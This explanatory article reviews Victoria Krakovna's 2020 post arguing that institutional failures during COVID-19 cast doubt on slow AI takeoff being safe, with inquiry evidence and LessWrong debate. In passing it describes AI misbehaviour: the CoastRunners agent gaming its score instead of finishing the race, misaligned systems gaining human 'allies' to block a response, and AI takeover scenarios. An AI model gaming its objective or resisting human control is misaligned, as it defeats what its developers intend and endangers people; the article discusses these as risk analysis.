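# Victoria Krakovna's 2020 post on what the coronavirus pandemic suggests about slow AI takeoff

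## What does the post argue?

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* is a short essay that uses the response to COVID-19 to guess how governments and other institutions would handle the gradual arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, published it on 31 May 2020. She wrote it for her personal blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a discussion site, and to the Alignment Forum, a linked site limited to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). She labelled it "fairly speculative" and asked for feedback.

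Krakovna's usual work is technical, but her coronavirus post is about how institutions behave. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna* says her doctorate spanned statistics and machine learning, and lists her as a co-founder of the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Tufts University's talk announcement *Paradigms of AI alignment* describes her as best known for a database of "specification gaming" examples, in which an AI system satisfies the objective its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. A year after the post, she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how one might train AI systems to avoid unnecessary side effects.

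Readers disputed Krakovna's comparison from the start, and official inquiries have since examined the pandemic facts she relied on. She revisited the post after the Omicron variant had spread and wrote that she still generally endorsed its claims and the overall analogy.

### Slow and fast takeoff

In AI safety, "takeoff" means the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As summarized by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

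Krakovna uses a different definition, based on economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first single year in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, roughly the recent world rate, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) should likewise come before a two-year doubling (about 41% a year). So in a slow takeoff, people live through several years of growth at about six times the normal rate before anything more extreme happens.

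In a fast takeoff, they would not have those years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a fast takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he described it as growth staying at about 5% a year and then everybody dying within seconds. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI (a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do) first, and that this version would already transform the world.

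"Slow" is a misleading word for this. World output has never doubled in four years, and Christiano's scenario would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's timescales. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The article reviews a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

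Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using economic output at all to define a slow takeoff, because humanity could lose its ability to steer events well before or well after growth picks up. He would define a slow takeoff partly by whether smaller AI failures come first and whether people are alarmed in time. Krakovna treats warnings and timely agreement as benefits that a slow takeoff makes possible, but under Kokotajlo's definition, a takeoff that never alarmed people would count as less slow for that reason.

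More recent work often measures capability directly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines the takeoff period as running from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and puts it at 18 months if a lab runs at full speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes another possibility, in which progress inside the laboratories is fast but the technology spreads slowly through the economy. Outsiders would then see little until the companies decided to release something. Krakovna's argument is about an easier case, since it assumes that institutions can see the evidence.

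### Why people thought slow was safer

Before 2020, many people in the field thought a slow takeoff would be better than a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave reasons for this view in an August 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project. Nobody knew then what form the AI systems would take, and a slow takeoff would give later safety researchers time to work on the actual systems, which could make their work several times more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the spread of concern through society would matter more. They could easily imagine public support matching or exceeding that for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. They also thought a slow takeoff would leave many developers with comparable systems. They were less sure that this was good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing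 one and make the world less vulnerable to a single failure.

The second of these reasons is a prediction about how people react to a danger they can see coming, and Krakovna's post challenges it more than the others.

Krakovna says her post expands on Christiano's earlier warning that slow takeoff, though more likely than fast takeoff, is not necessarily easier to manage, because it brings different challenges, including large-scale coordination. If one project leaps ahead of everyone, much depends on that team, but if progress is gradual, many companies and states get powerful systems at about the same time, and the careful ones gain little unless the careless ones can be persuaded to take care too.

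### The argument

Laid out in steps, with her wording tightened, it runs like this:

1. In a slow takeoff, institutions can learn from problems with weaker AI, respond to warning signs, and agree in good time that the danger is serious.
2. COVID-19 gave institutions the same opportunities.
3. Most of the world's institutions did not take them.
4. So, unless institutions improve, we should not expect a slow takeoff to have "a good default outcome".

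The last step is an inference from a single case, and Krakovna offers it as a reason to doubt institutions rather than as a general law about them. The word "default" limits her claim to what happens if institutions stay roughly as they were in early 2020, which leaves open that they could be improved.

**Learning from experience.** In a slow takeoff, less advanced AI changes the world a great deal before general AI arrives, so institutions will have had problems to learn from. Krakovna compares these problems to SARS, the coronavirus that broke out in 2002–2003, and to other epidemics that did not spread across the world as COVID-19 did. Institutions learned some useful lessons from those epidemics but did not successfully apply them to a virus with somewhat different properties, such as higher virulence and transmission by people without symptoms. She suggests that general AI may likewise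 differ from earlier AI in ways that make the old fixes hard to transfer.

She later clarified in the comments that by "less advanced" systems she meant the increasingly general ones people would encounter on the way to general AI, not narrow, single-purpose ones. I think this makes the worry more serious than if she had been contrasting chess programs with general AI, because even experience with systems similar to the final one might not transfer.

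**Acting on warning signs.** Krakovna points out that Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most of them did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Experts had also warned for many years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments did not stockpile medical supplies. She notes that some governments responded much better than others.

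She argues from the easier case to the harder one. Precautions against a pandemic were cheap, the risk was widely recognized, and its consequences were tangible. If governments neglected that risk, they are less likely to act on one that is less tangible and less well understood, such as the risk from general AI. I think this is the best part of the post. The argument assumes only that pandemics are easier to prepare for than AI, not that the two are alike in most respects.

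**Reaching a consensus.** Given past epidemics and plenty of warning signs, people could have agreed early that the coronavirus was a serious problem, but many were still calling it "overblown" and "just like the flu" as late as March 2020. Anyone who wanted a timely response had to act before there was agreement and risk looking as if they were overreacting. Krakovna expects the same with advanced AI, and finds it an "unfortunate irony" that people who dismiss the risk are seen as cautious skeptics while those who want early action look panicked.

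Krakovna argues that AI faces an obstacle that a virus doesn't, the "moving goalposts" effect. Each time a system does something new, people decide that the achievement was not real AI, and she thinks this could continue indefinitely as increasingly advanced systems come into use. Since then, the goalposts have not always moved in that direction. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* reports that many prominent commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of artificial general intelligence. The essay argues that no capability threshold has particular significance, so there will be no observable moment when general AI arrives. Its conclusions are much less alarming than Krakovna's, but if it is right about the threshold, a society that waits for general AI before agreeing on anything may not notice that it has arrived.

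### The "no fire alarm" hypothesis

Krakovna ties her third parallel to an idea from Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (13 October 2017). He claims that no event before general AI arrives will make it socially acceptable for everyone to treat its arrival as imminent.

The idea rests on why people leave when they hear a fire alarm, even though smoke coming under a door is better evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley watched how people reacted as smoke entered a room. Students who were alone did something about it 75% of the time, whereas people in groups often sat still. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* attributes this to a fear of looking foolish rather than a reluctance to waste effort. An alarm removes the embarrassment because everyone knows that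 everyone else has heard it, so people leave.

On this view, there will be warning signs of general AI but no alarm. People will hold back for fear of looking silly, while telling themselves that they are doing so because the evidence is uncertain. Yudkowsky advised acting anyway, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his description of the alternative, which is to wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

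*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm in this sense from a warning shot. A fire alarm is a sign that AI has reached a high level of capability and need not involve any damage, while a warning shot is an AI system doing something dangerous. The hypothesis therefore allows for plenty of warning signs, and even accidents, but not for a signal that settles the matter socially.

Krakovna expects the hypothesis to hold even in a slow takeoff, with people still calling the risks overblown until it is too late to address them, although several years of 19% growth would be hard to miss. Christiano, by contrast, expected that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, "crazy stuff" would already be happening and probably everyone would be "freaking out". When he and Yudkowsky came to this passage in 2021, Yudkowsky also brought up the pandemic. He wrote that the world was in a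 sense freaking out about COVID-19, yet the US Food and Drug Administration kept to its leisurely pace and nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories. He said this was a criticism of Christiano's whole essay, which seemed to him to picture the things Christiano found congenial, and not a comment on whether takeoff would be fast or slow. His complaint about the pandemic differs slightly from Krakovna's, which is that agreement came late. He objected that even once people were alarmed, the measures he thought obvious were not being considered.

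### Would rapid change produce better institutions?

Krakovna suggests that the upheaval of a slow takeoff might itself help create more competent institutions, because those that could not keep up would be replaced by others that could. She also describes a more chaotic possibility, in which the old institutions fail to adapt and nobody builds replacements quickly enough. She does not say which is more likely. In a reply to a commenter, she mentioned the possibility of using powerful but not yet fully general AI to improve institutions, but said it was unclear how well that would work, given how hard institutions generally are to improve.

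Krakovna therefore thinks success in a slow takeoff depends on institutional competence and large-scale coordination. She closes by saying that if institutions have not become more competent before general AI arrives, it is "not clear" to her that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. A reader could agree with this and still prefer a slow takeoff, since she does not claim that it would be more dangerous than a fast one or that it would probably end in catastrophe.

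The numbered argument is also not enough to support the comparison with fast takeoff. A slow takeoff could have a bad default outcome and still be much safer than a fast one. For it not to be much safer, the kinds of opportunities that institutions wasted in the pandemic would have to account for most of slow takeoff's safety advantage. Some of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case does not depend on governments or public opinion, because researchers who can study systems close to the dangerous ones will do better safety work. Krakovna's post does not weigh that benefit separately, though her phrase "not clear" leaves room for it.

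## Was the post right about how governments handled COVID-19?

The post was right on its main point. Official inquiries have since confirmed, sometimes in harsher terms than Krakovna used, that most governments had warning of COVID-19 and wasted it. Her claim that the lessons of earlier epidemics did not carry over fits Britain much better than East Asia, and she got one fact about the virus wrong.

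### The lost month

The broadest official review of the early response is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). Helen Clark, former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former president of Liberia, led the review at the World Health Assembly's request. On 30 January 2020, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert its rules allowed. Only a minority of countries responded with comprehensive measures. The panel called February "a lost month". It concluded that most governments delayed because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were still uncertain.

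This is close to what Krakovna described, and it is also relevant to the "no fire alarm" hypothesis. Public health had an official alarm backed by legally binding rules, and when WHO sounded it, most governments did little. During February, people increasingly pressed WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word those rules neither use nor define. WHO used the word on 11 March, when 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases, and many governments finally took concerted action. By then some of their hospitals were filling, so it is hard to say how much the word contributed.

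A month of warning was probably too short for governments to build the stockpiles of protective equipment that Krakovna had in mind. In early February, WHO's director-general was already warning of four-to-six-month delays for masks and protective suits, and countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Her complaint about the years before the outbreak is stronger. According to the Independent Panel, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had issued 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and governments never implemented most of the recommendations. One commission proposed in 2016 that the world spend an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. The Independent Panel expected the pandemic to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021, more than 2,000 times that annual amount.

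In Britain, misplaced confidence made things worse. In 2019, people at home and abroad widely believed that the UK was one of the best-prepared countries. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that it was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza, which officials virtually abandoned when the coronavirus arrived. The inquiry published its second report, *Module 2 Report*, on political decisions, in November 2025. In her statement on it, Hallett called February 2020 a lost month and said that the UK's four governments had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was ready.

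### What a week's delay cost

Delay did so much harm because the epidemic grew exponentially. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020), using European data, that cases doubled about every three days until social distancing slowed the growth. At that rate, cases multiply by 2^(*t*/3) in *t* days, or by about five in a week.

Governments also saw the epidemic late. Pellis and colleagues found that a new measure typically took nine days, or three doublings of the epidemic, to show up in the case counts. A government that relied on confirmed cases was therefore seeing the epidemic as it had been about nine days earlier, when it was an eighth of the size. Doubling a country's hospital capacity would have taken an immense effort and given it only three more days before its hospitals filled up.

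For England, Hallett reported that locking down a week before 23 March 2020 would have cut deaths in the first wave (up to 1 July) by 48%, or about 23,000. Knock, Whittles and colleagues estimated the same reduction in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). They fitted a model of transmission to data on deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys, then changed the date of the lockdown in the model. Locking down a week earlier reduced the modelled death toll from 48,600 to 25,600, while locking down a week later raised it to 132,800.

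So a week changed deaths by a factor of two or three rather than five, probably because the epidemic was no longer growing freely. The government had begun telling people with symptoms to isolate on 12 March and had advised everyone to keep their distance on 16 March. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a second modelling study of England, simulated starting both the voluntary distancing and the lockdown earlier. It found 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June if both started one week earlier and 93% fewer if they started two weeks earlier, which are factors of about four and fourteen. It estimated that acting one week earlier would have avoided about 34,000 deaths.

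The figure of 23,000 is an uncertain estimate. Knock and colleagues' range for the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so it could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. They add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported that the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the estimate's precision. But Krakovna's argument only requires that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives, which is much harder to dispute because it follows from the doubling time as long as the lockdown reduced transmission.

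Hallett's finding about milder measures may matter more for that argument. She thinks that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter and conceivably unnecessary. The governments that waited to avoid a costly overreaction ended up with more costly restrictions.

### Places that had learned

Krakovna noted that some governments did much better than others. The Independent Panel compared 28 countries, chosen to cover the best, worst and middling death rates. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to stop the virus outright. After SARS, governments in the hardest-hit parts of Asia had set up clear chains of command and central health agencies. When COVID-19 appeared, successful countries quickly adapted what they had developed for SARS and for MERS, another coronavirus. South Korea had lost 38 people and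 more than $3 billion to a MERS outbreak in 2015. An expert commenting for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine also credited SARS and MERS for the better preparation of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO questions about Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

The post's statement that institutions failed to apply the old lessons to COVID-19 is therefore too broad. It would be more accurate to say that countries tended to learn from the epidemics that had hurt them. The UK had four cases of SARS and no deaths, and it went on planning for influenza. (New Zealand managed to contain COVID-19 without having been among the places SARS hit hardest, so painful experience was not the only route.)

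The kind of lesson a country had learned also seems to matter. Countries that had been through Ebola, a very different disease, drew on that experience to coordinate their response and mobilize health workers. Britain's strategy was designed for an influenza pandemic and failed when a different type arrived. Krakovna's worry that old fixes won't transfer applies well to plans like Britain's, and less well to general skills such as tracing contacts or deciding who is in charge.

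The vaccines are another exception, though she could hardly have included them in May 2020. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for early work on vaccines. By 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, it was already backing candidates from Moderna and Oxford University. In April, public health experts called 12 to 18 months an optimistic estimate for a vaccine, but the UK began vaccinating people that December. Here, an institution had learned from an earlier epidemic and acted on a warning sign within weeks.

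It would have been hard to predict which countries would do well. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an academic attempt to score preparedness, ranked the United States first overall but gave it zero for public confidence in government. The Independent Panel found that neither the index nor the official assessments predicted countries' performance, because they took too little account of political leadership, trust in government and the ability to adapt quickly. Krakovna thinks success in a slow takeoff depends on institutional competence, but that conclusion is hard to apply because the best available measures in this field failed to capture such competence.

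Acting early did not guarantee success either. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March with 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths, while India locked down on 24 March with 434 cases and no deaths. By the spring of 2021, infections in India had surged badly enough to hold back its vaccine exports.

Krakovna wrongly says that COVID-19 was more virulent than its predecessors. Virulence usually means how badly a pathogen harms those it infects, and by that measure COVID-19 was much less virulent. Hallett gives a fatality rate of 9.6% for SARS and 34.3% for MERS, against 0.67–1.18% for COVID-19. These rates are not quite comparable, because the COVID-19 figure covers all infections and the other two cover only recognized cases. But symptomless SARS infections were not widespread, so counting them would not close a gap of that size. The error barely affects her argument, because the other difference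 she named, transmission without symptoms, was the important one. People with SARS did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill, so screening and isolation could stop it. Experts understood at the time that a virus that spread sooner would be far more dangerous.

### What Krakovna added later

Krakovna reviewed *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* after Omicron appeared and added new failures. The UK had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although it was well known by then that early lockdowns worked better. Canada and the UK had banned travel in response to Omicron when it was already spreading within their borders. Agreement on masks and airborne transmission had taken a long time, and the amount of cleaning still going on suggested that many people had not accepted that surfaces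 hardly mattered for transmission. She also counted the lack of new limits on gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new or stronger abilities) as an ignored warning.

Hallett's second report supports Krakovna on the Alpha variant. All four UK governments kept their plans to relax the rules over Christmas while cases rose, and changed course only when infections reached critical levels. Hallett called it inexcusable that they repeated the spring's mistakes in late 2020, because by then they had better data and ample warning.

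Krakovna believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling warnings similar to ones they have met before. Smaller AI disasters might train them in the same way. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, and Hallett found that the UK governments had no detailed plans for a variant that escaped immunity, although advisers had repeatedly identified one as the biggest strategic risk. The response to Delta is better evidence for Krakovna's view, because when that variant emerged in the spring of 2021, all four governments delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first.

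### Strong reactions, late

Two weeks after Krakovna's post, Sammy Martin replied on LessWrong with *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future). He agreed with her about planning, which he thought had gone as badly as the pessimists expected. But he argued that he and many other forecasters had underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was obvious. He called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Terry Pratchett novel's joke about people who are about to die and don't want to.

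His best evidence is the lockdowns. In early March 2020, most of Europe considered them completely infeasible, and behavioural scientists advising the UK government were nearly certain that people would not comply well enough. Governments imposed them anyway, and compliance was better than expected. Martin put the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects) at 0.6 to 0.8 during the European lockdowns. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. Knock and colleagues later estimated 0.68 for England in mid-April, down from 2.8 at the start. People also began staying at home before governments told them to, and in places where governments never did.

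The failed forecasts he collected are weaker evidence. The LessWrong user Wei Dai predicted on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. The actual toll was about 22 million. But Dai's numbers imply that the virus would kill 5–20% of those it infected, when the true figure was nearer 1%, so much of the error was about the disease rather than how people would respond to it. Dai underestimated infections, since the virus had reached more than 90% of people worldwide by 2023, according to the estimate Hallett uses. The strong reactions mostly postponed infections, which helped a great deal because vaccines were on the way.

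Martin described how the same thing might happen with AI. Over a couple of years, some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. Safety researchers raise the alarm but most people ignore them, nobody learns from smaller disasters, and governments and news organizations say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments hurry to ban or restrict work on AI, either just before the crisis or once it is too late to help. Whether they act in time depends on how fast the problem grows. He thought the same late measures against COVID-19 would have worked perfectly if each early case had infected only 1.5 to 2 others, and would have been hopeless if each had infected eight.

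This weakens the conclusion Krakovna drew from the pandemic, but not her account of it. If people reliably react once a danger is obvious, a slow takeoff has an advantage over a fast one even when institutions waste every earlier opportunity, because it leaves time for a panicked reaction to help.

The replies gave reasons not to count on that. One commenter expected a last-minute ban on AI development to last several years at most, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms that would soon make the restrictions useless. Martin himself wondered whether AI would provoke the same response, since people have a long history with disease and an instinctive disgust at it. Another commenter objected that people who stayed at home were doing what was best for themselves, which happened to be best for everyone else as well. On this view, the forecasters' mistake was to assume that other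 people would not protect themselves as the forecasters were doing. This would also explain why most governments showed no such reaction in January and February, and it would mean that nobody should expect one to a risk where caution burdens the people who take it and mainly benefits others.

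## Is a pandemic a fair comparison for slow takeoff?

LessWrong's moderators curated Krakovna's post, which means they featured it across the site, and the moderator who announced this called the comparison with slow takeoff "surprisingly apt". The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, summarized the post on 18 June 2020. The post later reached the final round of LessWrong's review of 2020. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and 211 people voted on the 121 that had received a review.

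Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who ran the newsletter, raised the most detailed objections. He agreed that the response to COVID-19 was worse than it could have been, but saw three differences between a pandemic and a slow takeoff.

### New problems, old causes

Shah first argued that COVID-19 posed problems people had no experience solving. He guessed that in earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 no such country existed. Most of the United States had probably never had a long stay-at-home order, so officials had to work out what one should include and how strict it should be. He expected AI to be easier in this respect. Powerful misaligned systems would do much more damage than weak ones, but the causes of misalignment would stay about the same, so people could find and fix them in weak systems.

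The LessWrong user Raemon was astonished by the idea that AI, which has no precedent, would bring fewer new problems than a virus. Shah replied that it depends on the starting point. Powerful AI would bring more new problems than COVID-19 did, relative to what people knew in 2020. But it would bring fewer, at least about the causes of misalignment, relative to what people will know two years before the "point of no return" (perhaps the deployment of the system that eventually causes extinction).

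Raemon argued more convincingly that people had made mistakes they needed no new knowledge to avoid. In Raemon's examples, the US Food and Drug Administration had got in the way of expanding testing, hospitals had not begun reusing protective equipment when it was clear that they would have to within a month, and everyone had waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed that they needed to hurry. Shah agreed, and edited his original comment to say that people had failed "even at existing, known problems", so novelty could not explain the failure. Krakovna similarly argued that governments could have predicted the mask shortage, because experts had predicted a global respiratory pandemic.

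That concession settles the argument about the pandemic, but the argument about AI remains open. If the causes of misalignment stay the same, a slow takeoff gives people a useful chance to learn, however badly they handled the virus. Another commenter doubted that the causes would stay the same, and gave the example of "ontological collapse". Suppose an AI system learns to value humans and then discovers that everything consists of atoms, and that the most basic description of the world doesn't include humans. It is unclear what the system would then value, and no weak system had yet failed in this way. Shah answered that people have made the same discovery. AI systems would presumably make it before they became as general as people, so the problem would either turn out not to exist or show up early.

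The commenter still thought we should expect doom if we can only solve problems after encountering them. Shah said this depends on what counts as encountering a problem. In his example, researchers rewarded an AI player for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and on one level it went in circles collecting speed boosts instead of finishing the race. The problem they found could be described most narrowly as a fault in one training method on one level of one game, or most broadly as AI systems sometimes doing things that are bad for people. Solving the broadest version would mean solving alignment. Shah did not know how to take the disagreement further.

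The boat example shows that a system trained to raise a score may do so in ways its designers never wanted. The same lesson applies to much stronger systems, but Krakovna was worried about whether a remedy that works on the boat would also work on them. The pandemic offers some guidance here, since general skills like contact tracing carried over better than plans written for one disease.

### More time, and the chance to prevent

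Shah's second difference was that institutions would have more time to respond to a slow takeoff. By his count, most took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected them to have several years to make the relevant decisions in a slow takeoff.

The growth rates support him. At one doubling every three days, an epidemic left alone for 60 days doubles 20 times and becomes about a million times larger. When world output doubles in four years, as in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, it grows by about 3% in two months. An institution with the same reaction time would miss almost nothing. (Output is an imperfect stand-in for danger, though, and AI systems could become much more capable while the economy barely moved.)

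Shah then made a large qualification to his own argument. He thought there would probably be no specific crisis to speed up decisions about AI, and that warning signs might lead to action on AI in general but not on the risk of extinction. Years of extra time help little if institutions act only in emergencies. In the pandemic, full hospitals forced governments to decide within weeks, but nothing had forced them to act on the expert recommendations of the decade before.

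The third difference was that alignment is supposed to prevent the problem. The plan is to learn from failures in weaker systems and never deploy a powerful misaligned one. Shah said he would be pretty pessimistic if the plan were instead to notice failures in powerful AI systems and then quickly mobilize institutions. He therefore thought the right comparison was with what people could have done about an unknown future pandemic before anyone had heard of COVID-19, given what they knew then. He did not know enough epidemiology to say whether they had neglected anything worth doing.

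Krakovna replied that people can prevent pandemics too, by having less contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by running laboratories more safely. Shah agreed that these measures would make pandemics less likely, but said that current technology could not eliminate them. He also thought it unclear whether civilization had done a particularly bad job of prevention, given what people knew.

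For preparation, at least, we can answer Shah's question from the record. The 2016 proposal for extra spending on preparedness came almost four years before the outbreak, so calling it cheap doesn't require hindsight. Preparation is not quite what he was asking about, since a stockpile of masks doesn't stop a virus from jumping to humans. But governments did pass up a modest expense against a danger that had not yet taken a definite form, and alignment work needs the same kind of spending.

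Pandemics are also easier to prevent in one respect, because nobody earns money by releasing a virus. Companies expect to earn a great deal from powerful AI, so preventing misaligned systems means persuading people to hold back something they want, which is harder than persuading them to avoid something they already fear.

### Was COVID-19 more like a fast takeoff?

Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong contributor, thought the pandemic was a poor comparison for slow takeoff. He thought the virus's sudden appearance in early 2020 was more like a very powerful system arriving after a long period in which AI hardly mattered.

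Barnett particularly disputed Krakovna's prediction that people would keep calling the risk overblown. He expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars are to anyone who goes outside, because AI would be doing a lot of important work before the world "goes crazy". COVID-19 was much less obvious. It took months of careful data analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, and most people could not see it affecting everyone around them. People also regarded it as natural, and it mainly killed the old. Barnett thought people conventionally treat old people's deaths as less of a concern while denying that they do.

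Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied that the virus had not come without warning. The previous two decades had brought swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, and people as prominent as Bill Gates had warned of the danger, yet most Western countries had failed to take basic precautions. He thought the comparison with fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never seen such a disease.

Krakovna agreed with Pace but also conceded much to Barnett. She had started drafting the post with a "medium" takeoff in mind, one that lasts months, and only later decided that slow takeoff was the better match. She now considered the response during 2020 most relevant to a medium takeoff, and the general level of readiness before 2020 most relevant to a slow one. She accepted that epidemics don't become steadily more severe the way AI systems would become steadily more competent, and called this difference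 a reason for optimism. She was "not very confident in this analogy overall".

This division changes what the post can support. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* draws its three parallels from failures both before and during 2020. The failures to apply the lessons of SARS and to stockpile came before 2020, while the wasted month of warning and the claims still being made in March that the virus was "just like the flu" came during it. The 2020 failures show how institutions behave when they have weeks to decide. For a takeoff lasting several years, the relevant evidence is the long neglect before the pandemic, which is less dramatic than the lost month but at least as well documented.

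Krakovna expected the economic effects of advanced AI to be obvious, but she thought people might not realize that much more powerful systems were close, because people are bad at reacting to exponential trends. She imagined that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, while others would say the concern must be overblown because their own robot was not trying to take over the world. She expected the share of people who took the risks seriously to rise steadily, with no widespread consensus until late.

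Krakovna's robot example is a good answer to Barnett because it uses his own premise against him. Living with a harmless version of something can make people less afraid of the next version, and as AI becomes more familiar, people will have met more harmless versions of it. Similarly, hearing that a respiratory virus was "just like the flu" reassured people because they had already lived through the flu. But in her example, a growing share of people also worry for years before there is a consensus, and a government can act without unanimity. Barnett could be wrong about consensus and still be right that a slow takeoff would produce enough concern for serious policy.

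### Readers who were gloomier

Some readers thought Krakovna was not pessimistic enough. Wei Dai expected AI risk to become politicized, so that a dangerous AI system would easily find human "allies" to help block an effective response. Competent institutions would then require large reforms to democratic politics. He thought people would have made any easy fixes by now, since so many already know that politics works badly. Krakovna had included the qualifier "unless our institutions improve", but Dai said he was just pessimistic.

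Another commenter argued that slow takeoff might be worse than fast takeoff. If the first powerful AI systems are aligned, their head start protects everyone, but a head start gives less protection in a slow takeoff. Alignment will probably also reduce performance, which gives unaligned systems an advantage. Institutions would therefore have to prevent unaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, until aligned ones could get ahead.

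Some made-up numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose the aligned system is six months ahead. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival and could give up half its performance for safety and still be ahead. If capability doubles every four years, it is only 9% ahead, and a 10% loss of performance would eliminate its lead. This argument doesn't depend on the pandemic, but it makes Krakovna's doubts about institutions more serious.

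Raemon pictured several companies with similar technology about two years before the decisive transition. Some would be suitably cautious, like New Zealand and Singapore, and others would lack the political will to slow down. The comparison overstates what the cautious companies could achieve, because New Zealand could keep its own people safe while other countries failed, but a careful company cannot protect anyone from a system that a careless one has built.

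Raemon also expected some regulator, or a department inside a large company, to act as the FDA had and justify its existence by using the one tool it knew. Shah said this did not match his impression of the people working on AI governance. He distrusted explanations that attribute enormous irrationality to small groups working full time on a problem. He thought institutions might try terrible policies, notice the problem and fix them. He admitted he could not explain the FDA's decisions.

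Shah was willing to defend the claim that institutions work well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%. These were upper limits, not his best guess. He reasoned that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. Krakovna doubted people's ability to coordinate like this, and the pandemic only partly supports Shah's view. Governments did close down much of ordinary life, but most waited until the danger was immediate, and an agreement not to build powerful AI has to come before it exists.

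Shah also pointed out that anyone who uses the pandemic as evidence of how well civilization handles problems should count the successes too. Humanity had reduced deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, which by the same reasoning suggests that it will avoid the worst effects of misaligned AI but suffer some fairly bad ones. Shah did not accept this argument himself, but offered it to people who infer failure at alignment from failure at other things. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* later deliberately took this kind of outside view, and criticized earlier comparisons as incomplete because they were written in the middle of the crisis. The successes are hard to apply to AI because partial success may not help there. Halving a country's infections saves many lives, but halving the number of dangerous AI systems may save nobody if one is enough to do the same harm.

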